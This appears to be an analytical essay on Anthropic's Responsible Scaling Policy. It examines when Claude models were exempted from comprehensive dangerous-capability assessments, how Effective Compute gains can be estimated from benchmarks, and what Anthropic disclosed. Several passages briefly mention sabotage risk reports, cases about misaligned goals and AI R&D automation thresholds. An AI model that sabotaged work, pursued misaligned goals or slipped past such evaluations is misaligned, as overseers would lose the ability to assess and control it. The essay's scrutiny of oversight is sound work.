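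"Consistent with" is about right, because the results would be surprising if Opus 4.1 were far more capable than Opus 4 in the areas Anthropic tested. But the results aren't an estimate of Effective Compute, because Anthropic didn't publish how much the baseline's scores would rise with more training. A gain of 1.8 problems out of 42 could correspond to a small or fairly large multiple of Effective Compute.

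"Transformative" is also the wrong standard. Elsewhere in the addendum, Anthropic reports no "dramatic improvements" and no "fundamental capability breakthroughs". A model can gain 4x without meeting any of these descriptions, just by improving at the field's pace for five months.

### Using an ASL-2 rule for an ASL-3 model

Section 3.1 is about confirming that ASL-2 is still appropriate for a model. Opus 4.1 was under ASL-3 from its first day, so the open question was whether it needed a stricter standard. It isn't obvious that the exemption clause applies in that situation.

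The clause applies to any "new or existing model" and doesn't mention a safety level. Under section 6.1 of v2.2, Anthropic may train more capable models once it has put ASL-3 safeguards in place, "conducting preliminary and comprehensive assessments as before". If preliminary assessments continue as before, a model that falls below the standard should presumably still be exempt from a comprehensive assessment.

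The same section contains the best argument against this. Anthropic may deploy a model that has passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and it has "confirmed" that the model is far enough from the next set of thresholds. Opus 4.1 was a new model, so either Anthropic confirmed this with the August tests, in which case those tests were not purely voluntary, or its confirmation for Opus 4 also covers the upgrade, as the exemption requires.

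In May, Anthropic said it had ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 "as required by our RSP". Mowshowitz quotes this statement in *Claude 4 You* and stresses that what matters is what a company can rule out. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic again said the model was below the ASL-4 thresholds, this time relying on automated tests and the earlier assessment.

The most natural reading of v2.2 is that the exemption carries over to ASL-3 models. Otherwise every small update to an ASL-3 model would need another full assessment, while a similar update to an ASL-2 model needed none, and nothing in the policy suggests Anthropic wanted this. But Anthropic could have avoided the question by rewriting the opening of section 3.1 when it issued v2.2, eight days before it activated ASL-3.

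The addendum's phrase "ASL-4 thresholds" also covers two thresholds with different requirements. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to need ASL-4 safeguards, but AI R&D-4 needs only ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals. If Opus 4.1 had reached AI R&D-4, the written case would have been the only unmet requirement.

### Ruling out a level that Anthropic hadn't defined

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article about the release of Opus 4, points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The May 2025 policy contains no public definition of ASL-4.

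Anthropic had openly dropped a version of that promise in the changelog for v2.1, which says the company will no longer commit to defining the next level's evaluations in advance because thresholds don't come in neat groups. To judge whether a model is dangerous enough to require ASL-4 safeguards, Anthropic needs a threshold and good tests, not a finished list of those safeguards. Version 2.2 does describe the CBRN-4 threshold, which a model would meet if it enabled a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class state weapons team.

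The tests were the weaker part of Anthropic's case. In May, Anthropic called its work on the ASL-4 threats preliminary. Its three main sources of evidence on biology were the creative biology questions, the computational biology tasks and the two days of expert questioning. For Opus 4.1, it repeated the first two, which were automated, but not the expert questioning.

Anthropic had already warned against relying on the creative biology questions. The questions have no clear passing score, and comparing each model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect", where gradual changes hide that a model has crossed an important threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.41, Opus 4 scored 0.45 or 0.47, and Opus 4.1 scored 0.48. Each increase is well within the margin of error, so the scores can't show whether performance is rising slowly or not at all. All three models scored well above the 0.10 or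 so that the researchers who wrote the questions expect from human experts.

### Was the exemption proportionate?

Mowshowitz thought, with a reservation, that it was reasonable to skip the full assessment. In *Opus 4.1 is an incremental improvement*, he writes that there has to be some threshold, since nobody wants a full round of testing for a hypothetical Opus 4.0.1. Because Opus 4 had only just moved to ASL-3, he thought a small upgrade was extremely unlikely to cross another important line, and he attributed most of the score changes to measurement error and chance.

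But he said the criteria "seem a little loose now that we're seeing them tested in practice". He guessed that Anthropic agreed, since it had run tests that its rules didn't require. He also suspected that Opus 4.1 was a bigger step for coding than the benchmarks implied. Some users told him it was much better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while others noticed no difference. Such reports are hard to interpret because Anthropic had changed the instructions for its chat app at about the same time.

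The timing of the next releases strengthens the case for an exemption. When it announced Opus 4.1, Anthropic promised "substantially larger improvements" within weeks. A full assessment of Opus 4.1 could have taken testers and outside experts away from models that were more likely to be dangerous. Opus 4.1 also kept the ASL-3 safeguards, so the stronger model didn't come with weaker protections.

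Anthropic could still have done a partial assessment by running Suite 2 and asking the ASL-4 specialist for another two days, without repeating the weapons-planning trial or the work with governments. That would have covered the thresholds that still mattered for an ASL-3 model with far less work than a full round.

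## Can outsiders check whether a model met the standard?

Outsiders can almost check the six-month criterion with a calendar. The compute criterion is much harder to check because Anthropic has published only some of the information needed.

| What a check needs | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| The baseline model | Its name for Claude Opus 4.1, but not for either Sonnet release |
| A scaling curve showing how the baseline's scores rise with training compute | Nothing |
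| The tests and their weights | Two examples of subjects, coding and science |
| Both models' scores on those tests | Scores on many separate tests, but no combined score |

The scaling curve is the hardest part for outsiders to reproduce. Anthropic could make one by training several models of different sizes with the baseline's methods and plotting their scores against training compute. Outsiders don't have those methods or the smaller models. If Effective Compute covers only the pretrained model, they also can't measure the new model's score, because customers get only the finished version.

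Scores for finished models are easier to get, because anyone with access can run public tests. But converting a score gain into an equivalent increase in compute requires knowing how scores rise with compute. By October 2026, Anthropic was publishing scores on a capability index that combines many tests into one number, with 169.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 167.93 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Similar numbers for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 would have helped, but an outsider would still need to know how many index points a doubling of compute adds.

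### An estimate from growth rates

Without the inside data, one can still ask how far the leading models usually move in the time between two releases, as with the 2.1x estimate for Opus 4.1. The growth factors in Anthropic's footnote to the policy (4.2x for computing power, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training) come to 35.3x a year before rounding. If growth is steady, the gain after d days is:

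35.3^(d / 365)

The time needed for a 4x gain is then:

365 × ln 4 / ln 35.3 = 142 days

If Effective Compute leaves out post-training, the yearly rate is 4.2 × 2.8, or about 11.8x, and a 4x gain takes 205 days.

| Releases compared | Days apart | Gain with post-training | Gain without post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 | 2.9x | 2.1x |
| Original to upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 124 | 3.4x | 2.3x |
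| Claude 3 Opus to upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 232 | 9.6x | 4.8x |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 125 | 3.4x | 2.3x |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 2.1x | 1.7x |

These are averages for the world's leading models between 2018 and 2024, not measurements of any Claude model, and any one release can be far above or below them. Computing power in particular grows in jumps, when a company pretrains a new model. The first model from a much larger training run may get more than a year's worth of growth at once, and an upgrade that reuses old pretraining gets none.

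Still, the table shows how much depends on the baseline, since two average four-month steps, each under 4x, add up to well over 4x.

At the same footnote's rate of 3x a year, six months of post-training is worth about 1.7x, and a 4x gain from post-training alone would take about 15 months. So for an upgrade that changes only the post-training, the six-month criterion would normally require a full assessment long before a 4x rule did. This is a decent argument for the six-month criterion, but it relies on Anthropic's informal 3x figure.

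### Pricing post-training in compute

A method for measuring such gains did exist, and Anthropic linked to it in the notes to section 3.1. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
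2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, a fairly small language model that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This extra training took about 0.1% of the compute used for pretraining. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to using more than 20 times the compute. It also beat a model trained with 7 times as much compute on question answering. It did not improve significantly on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

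Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than 5x on some benchmark. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's 3x a year is too low, because a technique's best benchmark is usually one that suits it. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, was worth more than 3,900x on following instructions and nothing on many other language tests.

The spread makes it hard to combine these gains into one metric. Suppose a technique gives a 20x gain on some tests and 1x on the rest. If the tests with the 20x gain get a quarter of the weight, the average gain on a logarithmic scale is 2.1x (20^0.25). If they get half the weight, it is 4.5x, so the result again depends on the weights.

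Anthropic's claim that it had no precise metric for post-training therefore seems fair. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in their individual estimates, which they took from other people's experiments. When they repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with more recent models, the gains were smaller. The method also can't produce a meaningful estimate when the original model can't do the task at all, which is a problem for tasks like computer use.

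Anthropic could have improved on the paper by running its own experiments, but it couldn't measure a technique's gain on small, cheap models and assume a large model would gain the same amount. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, usually helps larger models more.

Outsiders can sometimes get a minimum figure by finding an improved small model that beats a larger one without the improvement. Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like a candidate, since it solved nearly twice as many internal coding problems as Claude 3 Opus. But calculating the figure requires the training compute of both models, and the published comparison gives only their scores.

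Because cheap techniques can improve a model so much, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protections starting below the level of capability known to be dangerous. A single technique that improved performance on a dangerous task as much as 5x more training compute would use up most of the 6x buffer in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy.

### Estimating the gain from public benchmarks

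A newer line of research replaces the missing scaling curve with one from other companies' models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The researchers work at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic that also funded the work.

Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The predicted score is:

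score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the researchers can compare two models that have few benchmarks in common.

To relate capability to compute, they looked at three generations of LLaMA models from Meta. Each generation includes several sizes trained with one recipe, so the differences within it come mainly from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. A gap between two models therefore corresponds to a compute factor of:

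e^(gap / 0.168)

A 2x gain is a gap of about 0.12 units, and a 4x gain is a gap of about 0.23. Ho and colleagues also related their scale to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By that relationship, a model with a 4x gain can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long.

They didn't convert the gaps between Claude models into compute, but anyone can do so from the scores they published. The last column below uses the highest and lowest slopes among the three LLaMA generations, 0.20 and 0.12.

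| Models compared | Gap in capability | Compute factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.14 | 2.3x | 2.0x to 3.2x |
| Original to upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 2.6x | 2.2x to 3.8x |
| Claude 3 Opus to upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 6.0x | 4.5x to 12x |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 4.4x | 3.5x to 8.0x |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 0.04 | 1.3x | 1.2x to 1.4x |

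In the first row, the index is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June 2024 that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less than 4x ahead of Claude 3 Opus. This suggests that Anthropic applied its threshold correctly, but it doesn't show whether the threshold was set at the right level. One reader at the time wondered whether 4x was too large, since the new model's score on the internal coding test had nearly doubled.

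For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the answer again depends on the baseline. The upgrade was less than 4x ahead of the original version but more than 4x ahead of Claude 3 Opus. If Opus was the baseline and improvements from post-training count, it probably met the compute criterion as well as the six-month one.

These scores come from finished models, so they can't show whether a model met the standard under the narrow reading, which counts only pretraining. This matters a great deal for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the researchers used scores for a version that could reason for up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't do this, so some of the 4.4x presumably comes from extended thinking.

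The last row is the most worrying. By this index, Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it came out only 87 days later. A company that relied on such an index could have exempted Opus 4 from a full assessment, even though Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3.

The comparison puts Opus 4 at a slight disadvantage, because its reasoning was limited to only 16,000 tokens. Anthropic's own metric, which included tests from risk-relevant domains and a score for the pretrained model, might also have shown a much larger gain. But the example shows that a model can improve modestly on general benchmarks while improving significantly in weapons-related work.

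### Could an index tell 2x from 4x?

Outsiders usually can't check this for two close releases. Uncertainty about the slope alone can leave the answer unclear. A gap below about 0.17 units means a gain of less than 4x at any of the three LLaMA slopes, and a gap above about 0.28 means more than 4x at all of them. Between those values, the answer depends on which LLaMA generation Claude resembles. For example, a gap of 0.17 could be a gain of 2.3x or just over 4x.

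The capability scores are uncertain too. If the scores of the original and upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each off by 0.05 units in opposite directions, the true gain could be as low as 1.4x or as high as 4.7x, rather than 2.6x. Some error is likely, because many of the benchmark results come from outside sources that tested different models with different prompts and software.

A single number also describes Claude models rather poorly. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data, found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. Coding is one of Anthropic's two examples of a relevant subject, so a general index may understate the gains that matter for the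 policy.

The index is more useful for checking whether the growth rates in Anthropic's footnote are out of date. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, equivalent to about a 26x increase in compute, using their average slope. At that rate, a 4x gain takes about 155 days, close to the 142 days calculated from Anthropic's figures.

Their estimate for algorithms alone is about 6x a year, but the plausible range runs from 1x to 50x. It is better to compare it with Anthropic's 8.4x for algorithms and post-training together, since finished models benefit from both. Combining their range with Anthropic's 4.2x for computing power gives the following:

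| Yearly gain from algorithms and post-training | Time to a 4x gain | Gain over 75 days | Gain over 125 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 353 days | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 6x | 157 days | 1.9x | 3.0x |
| 50x | 95 days | 3.0x | 6.2x |

Progress may also have sped up. In the researchers' best fit, capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. At the faster rate, 125 days would be enough for a gain of about 4.1x. But in simulations with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time.

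At all of these rates, the average gain over 75 days is below 4x, which supports Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.1. Ho and colleagues' published Claude scores don't include that model. Over the roughly four-month gaps before the two Sonnet releases, some of the rates give gains above the 4x threshold and others give gains below it.

Anthropic's staff would face much less of this uncertainty. They could measure the slope on Claude models instead of LLaMA models, test every model in the same way and choose tests related to the Capability Thresholds. Someone with access to that work could check the compute criterion far better than the public can, so the policy's rules on disclosure and review matter.

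### What Anthropic promised to publish

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to release "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models". This included summaries of Capability Reports when it deployed a model, and plans for current and future comprehensive assessments. Version 2.2, which applied to Opus 4.1, contained a similar promise.

An exempt model has no new Capability Report to summarize. The general promise of "key information" might cover the preliminary assessment, but the policy doesn't mention that assessment by name. The policy therefore gives outsiders a firmer promise of information about models that Anthropic tested fully than about models it exempted.

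Anthropic's commitments to share and review reports internally have the same gap. It promised to share summaries of Capability Reports with its regular staff, give a smaller group a nearly complete version and ask internal teams to critique each report. These promises don't cover a decision to exempt a model from a comprehensive assessment, unless Anthropic chooses to write a similar report about it.

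Anthropic published detailed accounts of its full assessments, but neither of its explanations for the exempt models includes the date or method of a preliminary assessment.

In October 2024, Anthropic also said on its policy page that it would soon publish more about its methods for assessing capabilities. The later entries on that page, which run to May 2026, are mostly about changes to the policy and don't explain how Anthropic carried out preliminary assessments.

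### The outside review of compliance

Anthropic was to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. In version 2.1, Anthropic limited this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" and expected to adjust the list of commitments, since nobody had done such a review for an RSP before.

Such a review could answer some of the questions that outsiders can't, such as which model was the baseline, when it was assessed, whether anyone calculated a gain in Effective Compute and who approved the exemption. Whether Anthropic had chosen sensible tests and weights would probably be a question of substance. Anthropic didn't specify whether preliminary assessments were among the "main" commitments.

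It isn't clear whether any review has taken place. The policy page has no entry about one. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists outside checks on the company's risk assessments, including tests by METR and the US and UK institutes and a certificate for its AI management system, but no review of compliance with the RSP. Anthropic promised to commission the review but didn't promise to publish it, so one could have happened privately.

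In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic repeats the promise but drops the remark that nobody has done this before. That might mean a review has happened since, or it might just be an edit.

### Reports of non-compliance

Anthropic also promised in version 2.1 to publish information periodically about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Its fullest disclosure of this kind is the October 2024 review of the policy's first year. Besides the late tests and the missing elicitation techniques, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. It also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer.

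That review was candid and disclosed even a three-day delay. It also shows that Anthropic recorded when its tests took place and could publish at least the length of a delay. But all four problems arose under version 1.0, which had no separate preliminary assessment. In later entries on the policy page, Anthropic does not report any failure to comply, nor does it state that it looked for problems with its exemptions and found none.

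Under version 2.1, employees who thought an exemption was wrong could report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also had the power to interpret the policy and order extra assessments. There was to be a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board.

In December 2025, Anthropic published its rules for reporting suspected breaches of the RSP. AIWI (2025), a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, noted that the rules don't cover all violations of the law or other misconduct. They would cover a report that a model was wrongly exempted from a comprehensive assessment. According to the policy page, Anthropic expanded the rules in early 2026, adding more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

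The public may not learn the result, though. Version 2.1 said that Anthropic "will" periodically release information on these reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to tell the board promptly about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but says only that Anthropic "may" tell the public.

### The case for withholding compute data

Anthropic has good reasons not to publish everything that a full check would need. Competitors would learn from a scaling curve how much improvement Anthropic gets from additional compute, and therefore how good its training methods are. If Anthropic published the tests, the questions could end up in later models' training data and stop being useful.

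Under version 3.4, Anthropic may remove material from its public risk reports to protect trade secrets and training methods, public safety or personal privacy, or to meet legal duties. Outside reviewers of those reports are not allowed to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size.

Publishing internal documents also has practical drawbacks. In a discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant, apparently an Anthropic employee, pointed out that staff have to spend time checking the documents first and that readers may seize on a misinterpretation. A figure for Effective Compute would be easy to misread, since "1.5x" sounds more precise than the method behind it. Another participant could imagine a company publishing what Anthropic had published while actually having a weak or fake system, and publishing more documents wouldn't entirely remove that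 doubt.

An outside reviewer with access to the confidential data would address both concerns better. Anthropic's later policy provides for such a review, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that it is required only when a model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic has significantly redacted its report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review.

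None of these reasons requires Anthropic to withhold the result of a preliminary assessment. Anthropic could name the baseline, give the date of the last full assessment and publish a rounded gain, such as "less than 2x". A ratio doesn't reveal how much compute either model used, and because Effective Compute combines computing power with better algorithms, competitors couldn't tell how much of the gain came from each. A gain of 1x would reveal slightly more, since it would suggest that the new model reused old pretraining, but competitors can often guess that from an unchanged knowledge cutoff.

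## How were later releases judged, and what replaced the test in 2026?

Anthropic exempted Claude Opus 4.1 from a comprehensive assessment in August 2025, so Claude Opus 4 remained the baseline for the next release. Keeping the old baseline guards against small gains adding up over several releases without a comprehensive assessment.

Suppose Anthropic fully assesses model A. It then releases model B, which is 2x ahead of A in Effective Compute, and later model C, which is 2x ahead of B. B is exempt, but Anthropic has to assess C in full because it is 2 × 2 = 4x ahead of A.

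Anthropic could still misjudge C even with the right baseline. If it measured the two steps separately and slightly underestimated each at 1.8x, they would multiply to only 3.2x and C would look exempt. Testing A and C side by side avoids multiplying the errors, but only works on tests where A scored well below the maximum.

The six-month criterion limits how long Anthropic can make incremental releases without a comprehensive assessment. Counted from Opus 4's release on 22 May 2025, the six months ended on 22 November. Anthropic released two of the next four models before that date and two after it.

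| Release | Baseline that Anthropic named | Criterion it cited | Depth of testing for dangerous capabilities | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | None; it compared the model with Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | It quoted both and said the model did not meet the standard | Automated tests and a staff survey | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | None; it compared the model mainly with Sonnet 4 | Neither; it said the model was in a smaller class | Automated tests only | ASL-2 |
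| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | None | Neither; it cited "strong performance across many evaluations" | Full, including a trial with experts | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None | Neither; it used the same phrase | Full, including trials with people | ASL-3 |

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic quoted the two criteria word for word, including the explanation, left out for Opus 4.1, that it counts the six months in calendar time. It omitted the sentence about the RSO's discretion, but mentioned elsewhere that the RSO had overseen the decision on safeguards. It didn't explain why the model met neither criterion.

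Whether Sonnet 4.5 met the six-month criterion depends slightly on whether the six months are counted from Opus 4's release or from the start of its testing. Sonnet 4.5 came out at most 131 days after Opus 4, so it didn't meet the criterion counting from release. Counting from testing, six months could have passed by 30 September only if Anthropic began testing Opus 4 by 30 March, more than seven weeks before its release. This is possible, since Anthropic had begun testing early snapshots with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4's training data runs into March, which leaves little time for testing to have begun by then.

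The compute criterion is a closer call for Sonnet 4.5 than it was for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 probably reused Opus 4's pretraining, but Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on web data up to July 2025, four months past Opus 4's cutoff, so there was probably some new pretraining. At the growth rates in Anthropic's policy, 131 days of average progress amount to about a 3.6x increase with post-training and 2.4x without it. A model that improved slightly faster than average could have passed the 4x threshold, at least if post-training counts.

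Anthropic published these scores, among others:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Mark for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SWE-bench Verified tasks | 39.5% | 43.8% | 45.3% | More than 50% |
| Speeding up language model training | 2.8x | 2.5x | 5.5x | 4x |
| Speeding up a kernel, hard variant | 48.92x | 66.86x | 108.64x | Up to 100x, depending on the variant |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.675 | 0.475 | 0.850 | 0.9 |
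| Internal AI Research Evaluation Suite 2 | Not stated | 0.507 | 0.514 | 0.6 |
| Virology questions with images | 41.1% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 22.1% |
| Creative biology | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | No clear mark |

(The 4x in the second row is a speed-up of some training code and has nothing to do with the 4x in Effective Compute.)

The hard SWE-bench tasks are a real example of small gains adding up. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.5 points more than Opus 4.1, but 5.8 points more than Opus 4, the last Opus model with a full assessment. At the earlier toy example's rate of 5 points per doubling, those gains would equal 1.2x and 2.2x. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had increased the number of problems from 42 to 45.

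Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved on these two biology tests but improved a lot on some of the AI research tasks. So the choice and weighting of tests matter again, especially because two of the tasks with the biggest gains are about making code run faster.

Some of these differences are noise. In August, Anthropic reported a kernel speed-up of 72.65x for Opus 4 and 58.47x for Opus 4.1. A month later the figures were 48.92x and 66.86x, which reversed the two models' order. Sonnet 4.5's 108.64x is well above all four figures, but it also comes from the model's best run.

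Anthropic decided that a few of the AI research tasks were now too easy to be used to rule out AI R&D-4, the ability to automate a junior researcher's work. It relied instead on Suite 2 and on a survey in which none of seven researchers thought the model could replace a junior colleague. Anthropic had skipped Suite 2 when it released Opus 4.1, but later published a score of 0.507 for that model. Opus 4 had scored 0.355 in May, so Opus 4.1 looks much closer to the 0.6 mark. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Anthropic had been investigating a problem with its prompts.

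The Sonnet 4.5 card also explains an odd result from August, when Opus 4.1 scored lower than Opus 4 on the second virology task. Anthropic says it hadn't run that test on a version of Opus 4.1 without safety training. For Sonnet 4.5, it tested versions with and without safety training and reported the highest scores, which gives a better estimate of what an attacker could get out of the model.

As with Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and had no outside weapons experts question the model. It put Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 because the model did about as well as Opus 4, which was already under ASL-3, on tests related to that standard. This is a cautious reason to apply ASL-3, but similarity to Opus 4 can't show that a better model needs nothing stricter. To rule out a stricter standard, Anthropic relied on tests such as six computational biology tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 was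 clearly below the threshold on only three of them. Anthropic still considered the model well below the ASL-4 thresholds, though "trending towards" being able to speed up work on designing pathogens.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic didn't mention the policy's "notably more capable" standard, which doesn't refer to a model's size or class. It wrote that the RSP requires evaluations to choose a model's safeguards, and that it based this choice on tests for ruling out ASL-3 because Haiku was a smaller class of model. As a precaution, it also ran its automated ASL-4 tests, and Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them. Anthropic skipped testing by government partners because it didn't consider Haiku a frontier model.

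Anthropic could easily have justified exempting Haiku 4.5 from a comprehensive assessment under the policy's own test. The model came out before 22 November and performed about as well as Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had fully assessed in May together with Opus 4. Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% of the hard SWE-bench tasks, compared with 36.7% for Sonnet 4, and 15 of 32 Cybench challenges, compared with 22.

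Anthropic wanted to release Haiku under ASL-2, although its two most recent models were under ASL-3, so it had to show that the weaker safeguards were enough. The evidence was more mixed than Anthropic's conclusion that the model was "well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern". Haiku scored 0.76 on the first long virology task, and Anthropic's own rule calls for additional evaluation when a score is between 0.50 and 0.80. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a long virology task, Anthropic could also draw on human trials and expert questioning.

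For Haiku, Anthropic relied on other automated results. The model scored only 0.17 on the second virology task, mostly because it was poor at designing sequences, and scored below Sonnet 4 on three of the five ASL-3 biology evaluations. Sonnet 4, which was also classified as ASL-2, had scored 0.60 on the first virology task. Haiku's classification is therefore reasonable, but its safety case depends on the more thorough tests of Sonnet 4.

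### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a comprehensive assessment because the model "showed strong performance across many evaluations". Two months earlier, Anthropic had used the same words about Sonnet 4.5 in the sentence saying that Sonnet 4.5 didn't need one. So strong performance can't have been the deciding factor, or at least Anthropic hasn't explained what level of performance calls for a comprehensive assessment.

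The release date is a better reason, and Anthropic could have explained it in one sentence. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, six months and two days after Opus 4, so under the policy it needed a full assessment even if it was barely better than Opus 4.

Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had also become due for a comprehensive assessment on 22 November, because the policy covered existing models. The assessment of Opus 4.5 could have covered them too if Opus 4.5 was at least as capable in every dangerous area. It mostly was, but on the first long virology task it scored 0.845, below Sonnet 4.5's 0.89. In the card, Anthropic mistakenly describes 0.845 as the higher score.

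Opus 4.5 matched or slightly outperformed Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on most of the automated biology tests. It showed a larger improvement in a trial in which Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without a model's help.

| Virology trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mark for concern |
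|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 | None |
| Score relative to the group without a model | 1.32x | 1.82x | 1.97x | More than 2x |
| Average number of critical failures, out of 18 | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 | Fewer than 4.5 |

Opus 4.5 came very close to the first mark. Anthropic called the marks highly conservative, since even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. The scores and failure counts aren't fully comparable between trials, because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The relative scores partly correct for this by comparing each group with its own control group, and they show only a small improvement over Opus 4.

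Still, Anthropic judged Opus 4.5 "meaningfully more helpful" to these participants than earlier models, an improvement the automated scores did not indicate. It had not run such a trial for Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, so some of the improvement may already have been present in those models. The compute criterion would have missed it because that criterion considers only automated tests, but the six-month criterion served its purpose here, whether or not Anthropic had it in mind.

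### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also gave Opus 4.6 a comprehensive assessment, which it described in almost the same sentence it had used for Opus 4.5. The six-month interval doesn't explain the decision this time, because Opus 4.6 was out by 10 February 2026, at most 78 days after Opus 4.5, and the next six months would have ended in late May.

On paper, Opus 4.6 looks a lot like Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had exempted 75 days after Opus 4. Both releases raised the version number by 0.1. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also have the same cutoff for public web data, May 2025, which fits with shared pretraining but doesn't prove it. If they did share pretraining, Opus 4.6 gained no Effective Compute over Opus 4.5 on the narrow reading of the policy, which counts only the pretrained model.

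Anthropic may have assessed Opus 4.6 in full because it measured a 4x gain on the broader reading, because the RSO ordered the assessment, or because it had decided to assess its main Opus releases in full. There was also a good safety reason to do so, since Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out AI R&D-4, and a 2x gain matters more near that level than far below it. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate a junior role with current or near-future methods, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance.

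Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 more testing than the two criteria seem to require, but it explained its reasons less clearly than it had for Opus 4.1, when it named the baseline and set out both criteria. For Sonnet 4.5, it quoted the criteria but didn't name the baseline, and for the other three models it cited neither criterion.

### A promise tied to Opus 4.5

Anthropic had already begun comparing models to avoid having to decide exactly when one reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Under RSP v2.2, a model that reached it needed a written case about misaligned goals. With Opus 4.5 close to the threshold, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report meeting that standard for every future frontier model that "clearly" exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It would then comply with the policy whether or not those models had crossed the threshold.

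This promise handles small steps well because the reference model never changes. If models B and C are each slightly better than the one before, both are still compared with Opus 4.5, and at some point the difference becomes clear. But Anthropic didn't define "clearly", and it left the word out when it restated the promise in the Opus 4.6 card. It used the word again on its policy page when it published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, then replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

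### Risk Reports instead of assessments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one pauses while others continue. Anthropic therefore no longer commits to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

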